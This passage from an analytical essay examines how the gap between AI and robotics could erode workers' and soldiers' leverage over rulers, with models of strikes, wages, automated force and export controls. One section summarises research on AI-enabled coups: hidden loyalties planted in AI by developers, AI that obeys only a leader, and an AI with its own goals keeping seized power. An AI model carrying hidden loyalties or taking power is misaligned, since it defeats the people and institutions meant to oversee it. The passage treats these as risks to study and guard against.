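Economic models differ on what would happen to wages. Drago and Laine cite simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh. In one, the share of tasks that only people can do falls sharply and then levels off, and wages drop steeply before recovering. This resembles a long gap, in which AI takes over office work quickly and robots make little progress for some time. Manual workers would then be worst off at the start. Kulveit and colleagues use a related model in which automation continues steadily until no tasks are left, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. Workers should bargain early if automation continues steadily, but might do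 better later if it levels off.

Demand for manual workers could rise as well as supply. If factories hired more people early in the build-out, as Binder expects, strikebreakers would be harder to find.

Workers could still have political power even if their wages were low. An employer can replace one electrician with a former accountant, but a government can't replace all its electricians if the former accountants refuse to help. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating people as onlookers and leaving out organised resistance. It notes that many of the workers AI displaces are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers earlier machines replaced. Among those earlier workers, the Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 but had little lasting effect.

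However, Jedlička also expects some workers whose jobs depend on the growth of AI to join its owners in defending it. The builders of robot factories and data centres are the people best able to stop the industrial build-out, but they would probably side with the owners, especially if companies paid them as generously as they do in AI 2027.

### When leverage ends

Workers lose their leverage when rulers can get through a strike without them. This can happen well before machines can do everything people do. The machines don't have to be cheaper than people, since a government might accept expensive, clumsy robots for a few months to keep the electricity on.

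How much earlier leverage would end depends on how many jobs rulers can't do without. Suppose, for illustration, that these are a fifth of all manual jobs, including those in electricity, food supply, transport and arms production. If the number of robots doubles every year, there will be enough of them for that fifth about 2.3 years before there are enough for every job:

log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3

If the number of robots doubles every two years, workers would lose their leverage 4.6 years before the gap closes. In a seven-year gap, their leverage would last only 2.4 years, or 4.7 years if the number of robots doubles every year.

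This assumes that governments send the first robots to the most important jobs and that the robots can do them. The second assumption may be wrong, because power stations need many repairs, and repairs in cramped places could be among the last tasks that machines learn. Drago and Laine expect vehicles and specialised factory robots to displace people before general-purpose robots do. A few thousand maintenance workers might therefore keep their leverage after millions of drivers and assembly workers had lost theirs.

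Such an uneven process would also weaken workers as a group. Lorry drivers could bring a country to a halt by striking in the third year of the gap, but by the sixth they might have nothing to bargain with. A government could then buy off the electricians and ignore the drivers. Drivers who wanted the electricians' help would need to ask for it while they could still offer something in return.

Taxes also give people leverage over their governments, and that leverage could weaken before their leverage as workers does. Office workers pay a lot of income tax, and much of that revenue would disappear near the start of the gap. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies provided as large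 a share as oil does in those two countries, governments would have less financial reason to care whether their citizens were healthy, educated or employed, even if they still needed some of them to keep essential services running.

### If the gap is short

If the gap lasts only two or three years, the order in which jobs are automated may hardly matter. Workers would have little time to organise and could not repeat a failed strike, while rulers would have strong reason to wait for the gap to end.

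People could still secure institutions before the gap begins. Norway is the usual example of why this might work. It was a stable democracy with an honest, capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway differs from a country like Congo in too many other ways to prove anything. That is fair, but Drago and Laine also cite a study of many countries by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

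Oil states still need people to run their offices, hospitals and armies, so even this is only partial evidence about a country that needs hardly anyone, but it does support acting early. The paper *Position* (2026) argues that governments should pass a tax on the use of AI before they lose their reasons to look after their citizens.

Counting only the years after AGI arrives also understates how much time people have. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for upheaval that people cause because they *expect* very advanced AI, whether or not it has arrived. Office workers can still strike, and people can vote. A movement that began four years before AGI and kept some leverage for two years afterward would have six years, twice as long as the British campaign that ended in the second Reform Act.

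### If the gap is long

A 20-year gap would give workers time to build unions and parties, and to try again after losing a few fights. In the waiting example, a gap that long would also make a permanent concession cost less than waiting.

But rulers could use the same 20 years to stockpile supplies, monitor unrest with AI, and automate first wherever workers caused the most trouble. They could also keep people content with concessions that were easy to reverse. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* describes research arguing that British and Prussian elites in the nineteenth century changed trade policy to put off sharing power. Competition between countries could also discourage lasting concessions. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind others that didn't, and Forethought's researchers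 have discussed whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in an industrial explosion.

Two oil states show how much the pressure on rulers can matter. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were each ruled by one autocrat from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the figures were 263 and 109. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states. (*Position* lists Oman among the countries where most people live in abject poverty, which is hard to believe given these figures.)

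Drago and Laine doubt that concessions won this way are stable, since a regime that buys off its people can go back to repressing them. Oman's welfare state has lasted for decades, but Omanis could have rebelled again throughout that time, so its survival doesn't show what would happen to people who had lost that ability.

Governments will probably also respond differently. Jedlička expects the European Union, with its stronger tradition of protecting workers, to handle job losses differently from the United States or China. A gap of the same length could therefore leave people with lasting rights in only some countries.

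What workers ask for may matter as much as how long their leverage lasts. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people come to live on payments from the state, the state gains leverage over them. A government can easily stop a monthly payment, or threaten to. Shares that people own themselves would be somewhat safer, especially if many powerful investors held the same shares and would lose money if the government seized them.

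## Whether force is automated before the factory

If manual workers strike during the gap, rulers may try to force them back to work. At present that takes police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse. If machines replace the police and soldiers while factories still need people, workers could lose most of their leverage long before robots can do their jobs.

### Which parts of force need a body

AI could take over some police and military work as soon as AGI arrives, because that work is done at a computer. It includes reading intercepted messages, working out who is organising a strike and freezing the organisers' bank accounts. Watching a crowd or a border requires machines, but drones can do it without hands, and companies already make them by the million, though many wouldn't suit an army or a police force.

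Other tasks need something closer to a human body. Police officers search flats and lead struggling suspects downstairs, soldiers hold towns for months, and prison guards deliver meals and look after sick prisoners. To do these jobs without hurting anyone, a robot would need much of the dexterity and balance that home robots still lack, though a ruler who didn't mind hurting people could use a much less capable one.

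The deployment lag may also be shorter for force than for other work. Waymo has to satisfy regulators and make its taxis cheap enough to compete, but a government can exempt its own machines from the rules and buy them even if they cost more than people. It might still hesitate to use police robots against unrest, because one that killed a bystander could start a revolt.

Police and soldiers can lose their leverage even while people still do a large part of their work. Suppose a city has 1,000 police officers, 300 of whom would obey an order to break up a peaceful strike. If the job takes 600 officers, the order fails. If drones and AI surveillance reduce the number needed to 250, the ruler can pick them from the willing 300. The other 700 could then stop the operation only by fighting their colleagues, which is much harder than staying at home.

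### Three possible orders

The table shows who could still refuse under each order of automation, once AI has taken over office work. Here, the gap ends when machines can both do factory work and use force.

| Order | Short gap | Middle gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, then force | Soldiers and police, for a year or two at most | Soldiers and police, probably for a few years | Soldiers and police, perhaps still for only a few years |
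| Force, then factory | Manual workers, under threat, for a few years at most | Manual workers, under threat, for up to a decade or so | Manual workers, under threat, for most of the gap |
| Both nearly together | Workers, soldiers and police, with little time to organise, then nobody | All of them for several elections, then nobody | All of them for a generation, then nobody |

If factories are automated before force is, soldiers and police might not keep their leverage for long, even if robots lag far behind AI, because an industry that runs without people can make patrol robots as well as machine tools. Any delay in replacing soldiers and police after that would come mostly from law, from tasks that robots still did badly, or from rulers who trusted human guards more than AI.

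It is hard to know what soldiers would do with this leverage. Those with unemployed parents and friends might refuse to act against them. But armies have also seized power for themselves, and a ruler with an automated economy could afford to pay soldiers extremely well.

If force is automated before the factory, workers can still strike, but machines can break up the picket line. Machines can't so easily make an electrician do good work. People working under threat can work slowly or make mistakes on purpose, though this would be difficult if AI monitored them through a camera and compared their pace with how long each step should take.

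Workers who make and repair the machines used for force would have some extra leverage. How much depends on how fast those machines wear out. Say a government has 100,000 drones and its arms workers go on strike for a year. If the police lose 3 percent of the drones each month, they will have about 69,000 left:

100,000 × 0.97¹² ≈ 69,000

If a war destroyed 30 percent a month, only about 1,400 would be left. Arms workers might therefore be able to stop a war, but they would struggle to disarm the police.

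If machines replace factory workers and soldiers at about the same time, workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to stop them, until automation is nearly complete. This is the best order for ordinary people if robots lag far behind AI, but if the gap is short, they might not realise how little time they have. *AI 2027* comes close to this order, since robots fill its factories while the Pentagon gets first choice of them.

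A government that fears its own people would want to automate force first, but one that fears other countries would need automated factories too. Binder argues in AI Frontiers that a country with few people but fully automated industry could have far more firepower than a much more populous country without such industry.

### Why a longer gap may not help

If force depends mostly on drones and surveillance, automating it could take about the same time however slowly dexterous robots develop. A longer gap between AI and robotics would then make it more likely that force is automated first, because factories would need people for longer.

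This removes much of the benefit of a long gap. The table shows how many years workers would have in which they could strike and only people could stop them:

| Length of the gap | Force automated after 3 years | Force automated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| 10 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| 20 years | 3 years | 20 years |

Workers would be slightly better off if the gap lasted four years and the police stayed human throughout than if it lasted 20 years and the police stayed human for only the first three.

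Rulers' reasons to compromise would weaken too. In the earlier waiting example, strikes cost 10 percent of output a year, a permanent concession cost 100 percent of one year's output, and rulers would concede if the gap was going to last 20 years. Now suppose that after three years machines can suppress most strikes, which cuts the cost to 2 percent a year. Waiting then costs:

27% for the first 3 years + 20% for the other 17 ≈ 47%

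So rulers would wait. They would still wait if the machines only halved the disruption, because the total would be 76 percent. With the 2 percent figure, conceding becomes cheaper only if force stays in human hands for about 13 of the 20 years. (This leaves out what the machines cost and the chance that using them would turn more people against the government.)

### Taking power with few people

An automated police force would help an established ruler against strikers, but AI could also help someone seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators now need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of these people can refuse. If AI could do their work, a head of state or the head of an AI company might take over a country with a handful of accomplices.

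The paper describes several ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace staff with AI that obeys only him. A developer could hide a loyalty in AI systems that an army later installs. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview by Daniel Filan for AXRP, begins with how people stage coups without AI. One such coup failed in Berlin in March 1920. Troops backing the politician Wolfgang Kapp occupied the city almost without resistance, but officials wouldn't carry out his orders and a general strike shut down the city, so he gave up after four days. With AGI, Kapp could have managed without the officials, but he would still have needed the people who ran the trams and power stations, unless machines had taken over their work too.

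The argument therefore depends only partly on robots. AGI alone can replace officials and planners, but replacing soldiers takes machines that can fight and guard. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect armies to adopt these machines as they compete with rivals. They think the danger could begin before an army is fully automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces didn't intervene.

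That is more convincing about taking power than about keeping it. A plotter might need to control a capital for only a few days, and drones could do much of that work. Ruling an unwilling country for years means searching homes, guarding prisons and keeping the electricity on. After a coup early in a long gap, the new ruler would depend on manual workers for a long time, though many of them might not dare to use their leverage.

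Another problem, raised by a participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, is that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize the country for them and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI with goals of its own could keep the power. If it handed the power over, that would suggest people had succeeded in making AI do what they wanted. This danger might deter a careful plotter, but everyone else would lose their say whether the AI kept power or handed it over.

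Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest training AI to refuse to help with coups and having outsiders check it for hidden loyalties. An AI that reliably refused would provide some of the protection against coups that reluctant soldiers provide now. It would be a weaker safeguard in one respect, because anyone able to retrain the AI could remove the refusal from every copy at once, while a general has to win over soldiers one unit at a time.

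### Whether authoritarian states would grow faster

Rivalry between countries could also affect whether force or factory work is automated first. In a podcast, Forethought's Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. A country with such a government could lose the race to AGI and still build the most robots and factories.

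In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect countries such as China and the Gulf states, which have a strong industrial base and fewer restrictive rules, to play a larger role if AI progress comes to depend on robots that build chip factories. If better software is enough, they think the United States would probably lead. They think it about 50 percent likely that software improvements alone could keep AI progress accelerating.

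Davidson and colleagues add that progress through factories would spread power more widely than progress through software, because it would involve more of industry. More companies and countries could then share power, but not necessarily more workers, since by then robots would be running the factories.

Loose rules are not the same as dictatorship. Binder points out that if one American state regulates robots out of existence, the factories will move next door. The historical record doesn't clearly favour autocracies either. Dizikes (2019), in *Researchers find vast gains in productivity after countries democratize*, reports that countries that became democratic had about 20 percent more output after 25 years than they would have had otherwise. But an economy that doubles every year grows by 20 percent in about three months:

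log₂ 1.2 ≈ 0.26 years

A democracy that took four months longer than its rival to approve robot factories would lose more than that. Part of the 20 percent also presumably came from healthier and better-educated workers, who would matter less in an automated economy.

An early lead matters more if growth speeds up. If output doubles every year, a country that starts a year early stays twice as large as its rival. In the central example based on Forethought's figures, where growth accelerates, a country with the same lead has four times its rival's output after three years and eight times after four.

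Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* reaches a similar conclusion, that a leader could eventually produce over 99 percent of the world's output. But other countries might keep up by copying its technology, so the leader would have to make a determined effort to stop them. Forethought thinks this would most likely happen through the United States and its allies extending their export controls on AI chips and outgrowing the authoritarian countries. So even if authoritarian governments can build factories faster, they may not have enough chips to run them.

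Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3 percent a year doubles in about 30 years, and new technology usually causes much of that growth. An economy that doubled by copying its existing machines would have twice as many drones, but they wouldn't be 30 years more advanced.

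Authoritarian rulers have another reason to automate force. Since the Second World War, more dictators have lost power to people inside their own regimes than to popular uprisings, so a ruler may want to replace his generals with machines as much as he wants to control his workers.

### Armies and treaties in late 2026

Democracies are also moving quickly. On 30 September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. He promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*). The new body would be the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*) and would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters.

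*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable in a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. Congress has to authorise a new command, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

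The plan is good evidence of urgency but weak evidence that machines will soon replace soldiers, since the headquarters could open on time even if no robot can hold a town. Under the memo, the armed services must also set up career fields for robotics, so the Pentagon evidently expects to need people to work with the machines. And the command's purpose is to fight other armies, not to police Americans. Still, if AGI arrives in late 2029, as in the earlier illustrations, the command will have had two years to buy machines before the gap starts.

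International rules are likely to take longer. On 21 November, countries at UN talks in Geneva promised to develop rules within two years for weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted them to be, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. If the negotiators finish on time, in November 2028, the American command will have been operating for more than a year.

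Binding rules might do little to protect strikers anyway. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which applies to armed conflict and excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless negotiators extend the new rules beyond armed conflict, a government could sign them and still use autonomous machines against its own citizens.
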